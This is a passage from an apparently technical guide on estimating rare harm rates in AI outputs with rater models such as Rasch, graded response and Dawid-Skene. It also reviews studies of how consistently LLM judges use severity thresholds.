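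The Rasch model assumes that every rater is equally noisy, so it cannot represent one who is less careful than the others. But it can reveal labels that people do not use as an ordered scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that each threshold τₖ should be larger than the one before. The question about genocide in the hate speech data failed this check with human raters, and the dataset's creators reduced its five possible answers to two. The graded response model forces its thresholds into order, so it would not have shown the problem in this way.

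### From the scale to a harm rate

Once an analyst has fitted the model, the harm rate is the share of the distribution of T that lies above a cut c:

π = P(T > c)

Estimating each output's severity and counting the estimates above the cut does not give the true harm rate. In the example, the best estimate of an output's severity is 0.8 times the rater's perception of it, because extreme perceptions are partly noise. These estimates are less spread out than the true severities, so only 0.03% of them exceed 3.09, about a quarter of the true share. Counting the perceptions themselves gives 0.29%, almost three times the true share.

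To estimate the number of severe outputs correctly, add up each output's probability of being severe. An output that the rater perceives as exactly on the severe threshold has about an 8% chance of being severe, so it adds 0.08 to the count. Averaged over all outputs, these probabilities give a rate of 0.1%. Assigning each output to its most probable category would be worse than either of the other shortcuts. With one label per output, even outputs labeled severe are more likely to be moderate, so the count of severe outputs would be zero.

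The distribution also has to describe the right population. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected many more comments that looked hateful or supportive than a random sample would contain. They point out that analysts can recover the original population by weighting each comment by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without the weights, the share above a cut would describe only the sample.

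### Where does the cut come from?

A severity of 3.09 can't be interpreted by itself because, as Choi and colleagues show, an analyst can shift or stretch the whole scale, adjust the thresholds and noise to match, and get exactly the same predicted labels. Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 is a convention that removes this freedom.

The convention can hide a real change. Suppose a developer makes a system safer, lowering the average severity by 0.2 and halving the severe rate to 0.05%. If the analyst sets the mean to 0 both before and after, the rater's thresholds for harm will appear to have risen. To compare the two versions, the analyst has to hold something fixed, such as the rater's thresholds or the severity of some outputs that appear in both datasets.

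Labels also cannot show which rater has the right threshold. If one rater's severe threshold is 3.09 and another's is 2.89, the model will estimate both thresholds correctly and give severe rates of 0.10% and 0.19%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes the same issue in essay grading, where raters who correlate equally well with a standard can still differ in how harshly they use the scale. This difference has little effect on students' rankings, but it can change which students pass.

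The cut has to come from an outside definition of harm. Kennedy and colleagues defined levels such as hostility, dehumanization and support for genocide in advance, then proposed cuts on the fitted scale to separate them. A developer could similarly ask experts which borderline outputs count as severe. The experts would have to be precise, because moving the cut by 0.2 in either direction roughly halves or doubles the severe rate. Shifting the cut by the same amount changes the share of mild or worse outputs only from 10% to about 7% or 14%.

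### The assumed tail

The assumption of a normal distribution matters most at the far end, where there are the fewest labels to check it. Suppose T instead follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The standard deviations of T and the noise stay the same. The thresholds are free parameters, so we can adjust them until the rater's label shares exactly match those in the example.

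| | Normal T | Heavier-tailed T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater labels an output severe | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Both raters label it mild or worse | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Both raters label it severe | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| True severe rate | 0.10% | 0.23% |

An analyst who assumed a normal distribution would report less than half of the true severe rate. Severity falls off more slowly in a heavy tail, so there are fewer outputs just below the threshold for each severe one, and a larger share of the severe labels are correct. The same error could easily occur with AI systems. If most severe outputs came from users who had defeated a model's safeguards, they might form a separate cluster with few borderline cases below it. The raw rate could then be close to the true rate, and the correction would wrongly lower it.

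The two versions predict different rates of agreement on severe labels. If both raters labeled the same 1,000 outputs, they would agree on about one severe label under the normal distribution and two under the other, a difference too small to tell the versions apart. With 10,000 outputs, the numbers would be about 9 and 19, which is usually enough. Even then, shared noise could also explain the extra agreement.

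Researchers were slow to recognize how much the normality assumption matters. Welz and colleagues recount that early simulations found the polychoric correlation fairly robust to non-normal data. In 2019, Grønneberg and Foldnes showed that a common method for simulating such data had produced labels indistinguishable from those of normal variables, so the simulations hadn't tested the assumption. Later simulations that did produce non-normal data found biases that could be large.

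Careless answers can also distort the estimated correlation. Welz and colleagues developed an estimator that gives less weight to responses that fit the model badly. On a personality questionnaire, its estimate of the correlation differed from the standard one by as much as 0.3. An error that large would badly distort the estimated rate of a rare harm. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.80 to 0.50 would cut the corrected severe rate from 0.1% to about 0.005%. Their estimator may give a better correlation when only the tails depart from a normal distribution, but it gives less weight to unusual observations, which may include severe outputs.

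*Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* (Moss and Grønneberg, 2022) shows that without the normality assumption, or any other restriction on the distributions of the two latent variables, any table of labels is compatible with any correlation between −1 and 1. Even if the analyst knows each variable's distribution separately, ten categories are not enough to determine the correlation precisely. This is less of a problem for the rater model, because the proof allows any relationship between the two variables, while the model assumes that both perceptions are the same T plus independent noise. The estimate of 0.80 depends on that assumption.

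An analyst should therefore report the severe rate under several plausible tail shapes. If the estimates range from 0.10% to 0.23%, a confidence interval from the normal model alone would be too narrow.

### One scale for several harms

A single scale also assumes that raters can order all outputs by severity. That is plausible for hate speech, where Kennedy and colleagues could describe a progression from bias to genocide. It is harder to say whether instructions for making a weapon are more or less severe than encouragement of self-harm. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limitation, that the single dimension in their Rasch model only approximates LLM ability.

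Mixing different harms can make the correction wrong even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose one rater gives more weight to dangerous information and another to abuse. Each applies its own standard perfectly and labels 0.29% of outputs severe, and the two kinds of severity have a correlation of 0.80. Their labels would look exactly like the two noisy raters' labels in the example. The model would treat their disagreement as noise and estimate a severe rate of 0.1%, although the true rate is 0.29% by either standard.

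Checking the model's fit may not expose this. *Factor analyzing ordinal items requires substantive knowledge of response marginals* gives a case where ordinal data with two underlying dimensions look perfectly one-dimensional to an analyst who doesn't know how the underlying variables are distributed. Developers can reduce the risk by using a separate scale for each kind of harm, with its own definition of "severe". Each scale will then, however, have even fewer severe labels for checking its tail.

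## How does the Dawid-Skene method estimate error rates without true labels?

The Dawid-Skene method takes the labels that several raters gave to the same outputs and uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how common each category is and how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It doesn't need the reference labels required to correct a count with a calibration sample, or the assumption about how severity is distributed that a latent scale requires, but it does assume that the raters' errors are independent given the true category. That assumption is doubtful for LLM judges.

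### Five anesthetists and 45 patients

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with errors in patient records. Different clinicians may answer the same question about a patient differently, and often nobody can look up the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates. It then uses those rates to work out the most likely true answers, and repeats both steps. Each step is easy once the other's result is available.

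In Dawid and Skene's data, five anesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The first anesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, for 315 ratings in all. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these data and estimated that about 38% of patients were in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. All five anesthetists were fairly accurate, and most of their mistakes were off by one category. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 1.

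### The model

The model has a true share πₖ for each category k and a misclassification matrix Mⱼ for each rater j. If rater j gives an output the label yⱼ, the probability of the whole set of labels on that output is

P(labels) = Σₖ πₖ · Πⱼ Mⱼ[k, yⱼ]

For each possible true category, the formula multiplies the category's share by each rater's probability of giving the label it gave, then adds up the results. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is only correct if their errors are independent given the true category. The method estimates the shares and matrices by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable.

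No formula gives these estimates directly, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with vote shares. If two of three judges flag an output, give it a two-thirds probability of being harmful.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional outputs. The harm rate is their average. A judge's sensitivity is the total probability of harm among the outputs it flagged, divided by the total among all outputs.
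3. Use the new harm rate and error rates to recompute each output's probability of being harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

### A worked example with three judges

Suppose 10% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and three judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Once the algorithm has found these values, step 3 works as follows for an output with two flags. If the output is harmful, which has a probability of 0.1, the chance of this set of labels is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. The probability of harm is therefore

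(0.1 × 0.128)/(0.1 × 0.128 + 0.9 × 0.009) = 0.0128/0.0209 = 0.61

Equivalently, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. Each flag multiplies them by 8, and each pass divides them by 4.5. More accurate judges would move the odds further, so the method gives their labels more weight.

| Flags | Outputs | Probability of harm | Expected harmful outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 521 | 0.98 | 512 |
| 2 | 627 | 0.61 | 384 |
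| 1 | 2,283 | 0.04 | 96 |
| 0 | 6,569 | 0.001 | 8 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **1,000** |

The harm rate is the average of the probabilities, 1,000/10,000, or 10%. Majority voting would count all 1,148 outputs with at least two flags as harmful, a rate of 11.5%. It counts each output with two flags as 1 harmful output instead of 0.61, and it leaves out the 104 harmful outputs that received one flag or none.

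The majority vote has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 97.2%, so it has the same kind of bias as a single rater. If the true harm rate were 1%, it would give an estimate of 3.7%. An output with two flags would have only a 13% probability of being harmful, and one with three flags would have an 84% probability. Averaging these probabilities over all outputs would again give the correct harm rate.

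Dawid and Skene called the EM algorithm "slow but sure", and it is slow in this example. The vote shares give a starting harm rate of 17%, the same as each judge's raw rate. The next estimate is 16.3%. The estimate is 12.0% after ten rounds and takes about thirty to come within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. Stopping the algorithm early will therefore overstate the harm rate.

### Why three judges can be enough when two are not

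Two judges can produce four combinations of labels. The frequencies of the combinations add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. But the model has five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates per judge. Three judges produce eight combinations, which gives seven free frequencies for seven unknowns.

The seven frequencies contain the same information as three raw rates, three rates at which a pair of judges both flag an output, and one rate at which all three do. In the example, the rate at which all three judges flag an output determines the harm rate. Each row below describes a different set of equally accurate judges.

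| Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | One judge flags | Both of a pair flag | All three flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0% | 100% | 88.3% | 17% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 17% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| 39.6% | 42.9% | 100% | 17% | 7.3% | 3.1% |

With only two judges, the three rows would produce identical data. The harm rate could be anything from 6% to 40%, even if the analyst knew that the judges were equally accurate. A third judge distinguishes the rows, but the share of outputs that all three flag differs by only one percentage point between harm rates of 6% and 10%. A few shared false flags could therefore change the estimate considerably.

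*Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis*, by Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues (2012), shows how this works with real tests. They compared a rapid test, microscopy and a DNA test on blood samples from São Tomé and Príncipe, without treating any of them as the truth. Among children under five without a fever, 20 were positive on all three tests, and another 24 were positive on the rapid and DNA tests but negative on microscopy. In the model, the agreement between the other two tests counted as evidence that microscopy had missed infections, and its estimated sensitivity was only 50.5%. If microscopy had been the reference, those 24 results would have counted as false positives on the other two tests.

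In the same study, people aged five or over without a fever had a low infection rate. The rapid test was positive for 4.2% of them and microscopy for 2.7%. The model's estimate of the infection rate was 3.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 4.1%.

### Two judges and two populations

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if used on two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three free frequencies, making six in total. There are also six unknowns: a disease rate for each population and four error rates that both populations share.

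To see how the solution works, call the two harm rates a and b. The first judge's raw rate differs between the populations by J₁(b − a), and the second judge's by J₂(b − a). Within the first population, the judges both flag an output more often than they would if their labels were unrelated, and the excess is a(1 − a)J₁J₂. Dividing this excess by the product of the two differences removes the judges' accuracy:

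a(1 − a)J₁J₂ / [J₁(b − a) · J₂(b − a)] = a(1 − a)/(b − a)²

The second population gives b(1 − b)/(b − a)² in the same way, and these two equations are enough to find a and b. If the harm rates were equal, both differences would be zero and the method would fail.

Evaluators could easily find two populations of AI outputs with different harm rates, such as ordinary traffic and stress tests. Finding two on which the judges have the same error rates would be harder. If the error rates differ, that difference could appear in the method's estimates as a difference in harm rates.

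Estimates can be imprecise even when there are enough frequencies to solve for the unknowns. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work by Gustafson showing that some identifiable models need very large samples, while some non-identifiable models give reasonable estimates with moderate prior information.

### Four categories, and checking the fit

With K categories and J raters, there are Kᴶ − 1 free frequencies and (K − 1) + J·K(K − 1) unknowns. Three raters using four severity labels can produce 64 combinations, which gives 63 free frequencies for 39 unknowns: three category shares and twelve error rates for each rater. Two raters would give only 15 free frequencies for 27 unknowns.

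A model with more unknowns than observed frequencies is not identifiable, but having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee that it is. If one of three binary judges flags outputs at random, there are still seven frequencies and seven unknowns, but the random judge adds no information about harm. The analyst effectively has only two judges, which is too few to identify the model.

An analyst can test the model when the labels provide more independent frequencies than the model has unknowns. Three binary judges provide only as many frequencies as unknowns, so the model can usually fit their labels perfectly even if its assumptions are false. Five binary raters provide 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) examined two such collections of ratings, one of tooth decay in dental X-rays and one of whether one sentence implies another. The Dawid-Skene model failed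 goodness-of-fit tests, but a model that allowed some items to be harder than others passed. Raters tend to make mistakes together on items that are hard for everyone, which violates the Dawid-Skene assumption of conditional independence.

Pullin and colleagues illustrate model checking by comparing the share of category 2 ratings in the anesthetists' data with the share in data simulated from the fitted model. They find a good match but note that this is only an illustration. The EM estimates reproduce each rater's overall label shares exactly, whether or not the errors are independent, so this check has little power to detect shared errors. A better check would compare how often pairs or groups of raters give the same label.

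### Swapped categories and false peaks

Even when the model is identifiable, more than one solution fits the labels. In the three-judge example, a harm rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% fits exactly as well as a harm rate of 90% with a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 20%. The second solution swaps the names of the two categories. With four categories, there are 24 ways to assign the names.

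With two categories, analysts usually deal with swapping by assuming that judges do better than chance, so that J is positive. Starting EM from vote shares normally leads to the sensible solution. In a Bayesian analysis, swapping produces two peaks in the distribution of plausible values, and averaging over both would give a meaningless harm rate of 50%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* shows how to constrain the model to one peak, or to allow raters who are usually wrong if the analyst has reason to expect them.

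EM can also stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but worse than a more distant one. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, so the algorithm can't move to a worse solution on the way to a better one. Analysts therefore run it from several starting points and keep the solution that makes the observed labels most probable. A starting point that gives every output the same probability of harm is useless, because every judge then appears to flag harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, and the estimates never change.

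### The row for a rare category

Three patients in the 1979 data show how fragile the estimates for a rare category can be. The original analysis placed three of the 45 patients in category 4. All seven ratings of one of them were 4, but most ratings of the other two were 3. The second anesthetist gave a 4 to these three patients and no others. Once the algorithm puts all three in category 4, that anesthetist appears to identify every category 4 patient and never to give a 4 by mistake, so a single 4 from this rater is enough to outweigh all the other raters.

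Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are rarely plausible. Their Bayesian version adds imaginary labels to every row of every matrix, by default eight per row, with 60% of them correct. This is roughly like having already seen the rater make a few mistakes, so no estimate can reach zero. When they refitted the data, both disputed patients moved to category 3, and only one patient remained in category 4.

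The Bayesian result is more believable, but it depends heavily on the imaginary labels. An anesthetist who rated each patient once had labeled at most three patients from category 4, so the eight imaginary labels outnumbered the real ones. The same would happen with severe outputs. If 0.2% of 1,000 outputs are severe, each judge's severe row is estimated from about two real outputs, and nobody knows for certain which two.

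The prior on the category shares is an even bigger problem for estimating a harm rate. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds the equivalent of three imaginary items to each category. They estimate that category 4 contains 7.5% of patients, although they assign only one patient in 45 (2.2%) to it. Adding three imaginary patients to each of the four categories would turn one in 45 into four in 57, or 7.0%, which accounts for most of the difference. Pullin and colleagues treat the shares as a side issue because they mainly want to know about the raters and the individual patients, but a harm rate is itself a share. With 1,000 outputs and no sign of severe harm, the same default would give a severe rate of about 0.3%.

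One common way to make the matrices easier to estimate is the hierarchical version of the model, which Paun and colleagues introduced in 2018. It assumes that the raters' error rates come from a common distribution, so the other raters' labels help estimate the error rates of a rater with few labels. It generally predicted true categories better than the original model. It helps less when all the judges have labeled the same two severe outputs than it would if each had labeled different outputs, because the other judges' labels don't cover any additional severe cases.

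The class-conditional version assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely, which reduces the number of error rates per rater from twelve to four on a four-point scale. But it treats calling a severe output harmless as no less likely than calling it moderate. In the anesthetists' data, the full model predicted held-out patients better by 11.7 units of log probability, with a standard error of 3.2. (Pullin and colleagues' text names the simpler model as the preferred one, but their figures favor the full model.)

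### Use on LLM judges

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene to LLM judges to estimate how often one model's answers beat another's. Researchers now routinely use the method as a baseline for combining judges' labels.

The method is appealing for rare harms mainly because it doesn't need human labels, which are scarce. It can estimate a judge's specificity from 100,000 outputs that no human has checked, because nearly all of them are harmless and the judges' agreement identifies most of the harmless ones.

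The Dawid-Skene method needs many outputs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested panels of five LLM judges on data that people had also rated. On 1,600 news summaries rated on a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for the judges' average score. With only 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared (0.529 compared with 0.526). In a second test with 30 randomly chosen panels and 50 items, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the simple average on all three datasets. This is unsurprising because five judges and a five-point scale require estimates of 100 error rates, and 50 items supply only 250 labels. Ahn's latent-scale model lost less accuracy on small sets.

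These correlations concern ranking, not harm rates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives a more direct warning. It used 17 LLM judges to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, then selected the half of the items on which the Dawid-Skene probabilities showed the least uncertainty. The majority vote was still wrong on 22% of those items. If 17 reasonably accurate judges made independent errors, their majority should almost never be wrong on these items. Either the judges shared mistakes or the human preferences were unreliable, and probably both were true.

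### Two levels compared with three or more

Using more severity levels makes it harder even to rank systems. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied when unlimited judge labels, without any human labels, are enough to rank several AI systems correctly. With two levels, one judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. LLMs tend to favor their own answers, so a judge's error rates may differ on its own output. In that case, two judges and four systems are enough if each judge has the same error rates on all systems other than itself.

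With three or more severity levels, a judge can have the same error rates on every system and still rank the systems incorrectly. Suppose a judge labels 8% of one system's outputs moderate and 2% severe, and 3% of another's moderate and 1.5% severe. If the judge makes no mistakes, the first system has the higher rate of severe harm. If the judge instead labels 15% of moderate outputs severe and makes no other errors, the true severe rates are 0.6% for the first system and 1.0% for the second, so the order is reversed. Both explanations fit the label shares perfectly, and in each the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

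Vossler and colleagues prove this geometrically. With three levels, each row of the judge's matrix is a point, and the three points form a triangle. A system's label shares are a point inside the triangle, and that point's position relative to the corners gives the system's true shares. Moving the corners can change which system is closer to the "severe" corner. With two levels, the triangle becomes a line segment, and moving its ends changes the estimated harm rates but can't change the order of the systems along it.

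This is consistent with the count of 63 frequencies for 39 unknowns because the two results use different data. The proof uses only how often each judge gives each label to each system. Dawid-Skene also uses which labels the judges gave to the same output, and it assumes that their errors are independent. That extra information can make the shares identifiable, but only if the assumption holds. If it fails, the estimated shares may look precise but be wrong.

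The theorem proves only that some rankings can't be recovered. To test how much this matters in practice, Vossler and colleagues applied a Bayesian model in which a judge's error rates can vary between systems to five benchmarks. On three of them, allowing large variations hardly changed the ranking, with correlations above 0.95 between the new ranking and the original. On the other two, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.86. The number of levels in the grading scale did not predict which rankings would be stable. MMLU-Pro grades answers as right or wrong, while two of the stable benchmarks use longer scales. The systems differed clearly in quality on MT-Bench, one of the stable benchmarks, but were close together on Omni-MATH, so small changes in the judges' assumed errors could reorder them there.

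The model's 95% intervals for each system's rank were also more reliable than the usual ones. They contained the true rank 74% of the time on Omni-MATH and 89–100% on the other benchmarks. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the data and treats the judges as accurate, contained it 37% of the time on Omni-MATH and 47% on MMLU-Pro.

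## Do LLM judges use a severity scale as the latent-scale models assume?

A latent-scale model assumes that each judge applies the same ordered thresholds to every output on one shared scale. This is a stronger assumption than a free misclassification matrix makes, so the model needs fewer parameters. LLM judges only partly meet it. In a large test on hate speech, they ordered comments much as people did, but their thresholds were least orderly for the most severe categories. Other tests show that thresholds differ widely between judges and can move when the prompt or the model version changes.

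### Hate speech: a similar order but different thresholds

Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine LLMs the ten-question hate speech survey that Kennedy and colleagues had calibrated on 11,143 people. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Llama 3.3 70B. Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale using only the models' answers about 5,990 comments and compared it with the human one. The two scales ordered the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

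Questions about disrespect and insults had similar spacing on the two scales, but questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further up the LLMs' scale. A comment had to be more extreme before the LLMs labeled it as dehumanizing people or calling for their killing.

The thresholds between answers were also out of order on these three questions. In the Rasch model, each threshold is the point on the severity scale where a judge is equally likely to choose an answer or the one below it. If a question has three answers and its thresholds are at 1 and −1, which is the wrong order, the probability of the middle answer never exceeds 16%. As severity rises, the most likely answer jumps from the lowest to the highest.

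Disordered thresholds mean that the middle labels carry little information. The judge doesn't have the labels backwards, because its average answer still rises with severity. The problem may come more from the questions than from the LLMs, since a comment either calls for mass killing or doesn't, and the human scale also uses only two answers for each of these three questions. But a harm scale could easily have the same problem if judges treat severe harm as yes-or-no. A graded response model can still fit such a judge by making the middle bands very narrow. The common labels then provide little information about the severe threshold, so the model loses much of its advantage.

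Judges that all jump at the same point will agree closely, so high agreement does not rule this problem out. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.758 among the LLMs and 0.697 among people.

Sachdeva and Boudol also placed each LLM on the human scale, using 70 comments, each labeled by more than 200 people. All nine LLMs rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. The differences between models were large, with Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds for rating a comment as hateful (a correlation of 0.52), which brought them closer to people.

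A single shift per judge cannot describe these differences. When asked whether a comment was hate speech, every LLM said yes even more readily than its other answers predicted. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the LLMs were generally more reluctant than predicted. One comment described violence against disabled people, and about 88% of both people and LLMs agreed that it was violent. But 75% of people also considered it a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the severe questions more literally and that safety training makes them apply the general label too broadly. Counting LLM labels could therefore overstate the amount of hate speech overall and understate its worst forms.

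The thresholds also depended on whom a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an adjustment for each pairing of the nine LLMs with the 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine LLMs had lower thresholds for finding hate in comments about Muslims, while most had higher thresholds for comments about gay people. A latent-scale model with one set of thresholds per judge cannot represent this variation, and the raw rate will depend partly on which groups the outputs mention.

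### Why a ranking can hide a large shift

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared the average scores of twelve LLM judges on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between the judges. The main hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the data were collected, but several of the tests described below, including those of pass marks and corrections, were added afterwards.

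Correlation doesn't reflect the difference because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. But the shift moves some scores across a cut, and the share of outputs above the cut changes more when more scores lie near it. The 219-point gap is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the human scores. If severity were normally distributed and two judges differed by that much, one could put 1% of outputs above the severe cut and the other 13%, even though both ranked the outputs identically.

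In the audit, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, shows the effect at a pass mark of 600. Compared with the human graders, it wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%, so its pass rate was 55 percentage points too low. Correcting its average level with 100 human-scored essays reduced the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%. The judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays, but its pass rate was only 6 points too high because most of the errors canceled.

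Another correction matched the whole distribution of the judge's scores to that of the human scores. For Nova Lite, it produced 14% wrong fails and 14% wrong passes, which cancel out and give the correct pass rate. Across all the judges, however, it predicted individual scores less accurately than the simple shift, with a typical error of 178 points compared with 160 for the shift. The best correction for individual labels may therefore not be the best for estimating a rate.

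A shift may also differ between levels. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this pattern is an artifact, because the human graders overrated some of the essays they scored very highly. The audit avoided the artifact on four sets of English essays by using one human grader to sort the essays and a second to check the judges. The judges compressed the scale on two sets, stretched it on one, and did neither on the fourth.

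These numbers come from essay scoring and may not carry over to harm ratings. Most essays score near the middle of the scale, while most AI outputs are harmless, and developers train their models specifically on what counts as harmful. But the arithmetic of a shift is the same for both, and the resulting error matters more when harm is rare. An error of six percentage points may be tolerable in a pass rate, but it would be six times as large as a harm rate of 1%.

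### Labels that judges rarely use

*LLM Judges as Raters* finds that judges use the ends of a scale differently from people, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges avoided extreme ratings. If judges did this with severity labels, they would report too little severe harm.

The bias can also go the other way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of essays on six traits, each with five levels. People put 25.4% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the five LLM judges put more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait there. People used the lowest level for 11 of 3,096 ratings (0.4%), while the LLMs used it for between 2% and 24% of theirs. An evaluator using the LLM ratings would have overestimated the frequency of this rarest category at least fivefold.

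A latent-scale model can accommodate unusual label shares by giving each judge its own thresholds, as long as the judge uses every label. If a judge never uses a label, the model can't estimate a threshold for it. Choi and colleagues give the example of two judges scoring on a five-point scale, where the first uses all five scores and the second uses only 3, 4 and 5. The graded response model estimates four thresholds for the first judge but only two for the second. Similarly, if a judge never labels an output severe, its labels give no direct information about its severe threshold. The analyst would have to estimate the severe rate from the mild and moderate labels and the assumed shape of the tail.

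### Do the thresholds stay in place?

A latent-scale model can handle a change in the mix of outputs only if the judge's thresholds stay where they were.

Choi and colleagues tested whether trivial changes to a prompt affect how a judge uses its scale. They made three variants of each grading prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five words, and gave them to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven are now well behind the leading models. The researchers then fitted a graded response model in which each version of the prompt had its own thresholds and discrimination, but each item's latent quality was the same across versions.

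They measured prompt consistency by calculating how much the latent quality varied among items with the same label, then how much that spread changed between prompts. They accepted a coefficient of variation of up to 0.10. For reliability, they required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from real differences between items rather than estimation uncertainty.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. For news summaries, GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria, with variation of 0.05 or 0.06, but its variation on the fourth was 0.29. On image tasks, no judge met the consistency standard on any criterion, and variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

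More detailed instructions generally reduced variation. When GPT-4o judged whether a chatbot's reply sounded natural, they reduced its variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason before answering reduced it further to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason roughly doubled its variation on all five dialogue criteria.

These results are a reason to be careful with prompts, but they don't show how much a prompt changes the estimated harm rate. A typo that lowered all of a judge's thresholds equally might barely change the spread of quality within each label, yet it would increase the number of severe labels. Evaluators who need a harm rate should compare the thresholds across prompts or, more simply, the label shares on the same outputs.

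The image tasks also show that judges can respond consistently to something other than the quality people are rating. Reliability was high, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's. On some tasks, the latent-scale model's estimate of quality stayed level or fell as the human score rose.

Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech survey provides more direct evidence of moving thresholds. When they reversed the question order so that the genocide question came first, the four least capable models' odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell significantly, by factors of 1.31 to 1.84. If each output had only a small chance of being flagged, the largest drop would cut the raw flag rate almost in half. Asking one question per prompt instead of all ten nearly doubled the same odds for MiniMax M2.5 but didn't change them for Claude Opus 4.6.

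Replacing the judge with a newer version can have a larger effect. In the essay audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that upgraded its judge could mistake such a shift for a change in students' writing, as could a developer tracking harm over time for a change in harm. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. A similar check for a harm judge would need outputs near the severe threshold, because harmless ones provide little information about where it lies.

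Thresholds may not carry over between tasks either. When the audit's judges gave each Brazilian essay one overall score instead of five partial scores, their average levels moved by as much as 0.79 standard deviations. This is a reason to hesitate before applying a judge's thresholds from hate speech to the same judge's ratings of dangerous advice, even if the label names are the same.

### Ordered thresholds compared with a free matrix

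With K labels, a graded response model has K parameters per judge (one discrimination and K − 1 thresholds), while a free misclassification matrix has K(K − 1). For four severity labels, that is 4 parameters per judge compared with 12.

Ahn tested AGORA alongside Dawid-Skene. AGORA is a latent-scale model that combines a graded response model with a prior that reduces the influence of uninformative judges. The main panel of five judges was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The datasets were news summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and English-to-German translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings.

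| Dataset | Items | AGORA, all items | Dawid-Skene, all items | AGORA, 50 items | Dawid-Skene, 50 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.529 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.678 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.409 | 0.399 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the full datasets. With only 50 items, AGORA lost less accuracy than Dawid-Skene and beat it on 83–100% of 30 random panels, depending on the dataset. The free matrix had too little data. On SummEval, 25% of its cells had fewer than five observations when Ahn used all the items, and 86% did with 50 items.

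AGORA was also less affected by judges that rated at random. When Ahn added up to eight of them to panels rating 50 summaries, Dawid-Skene's correlation fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

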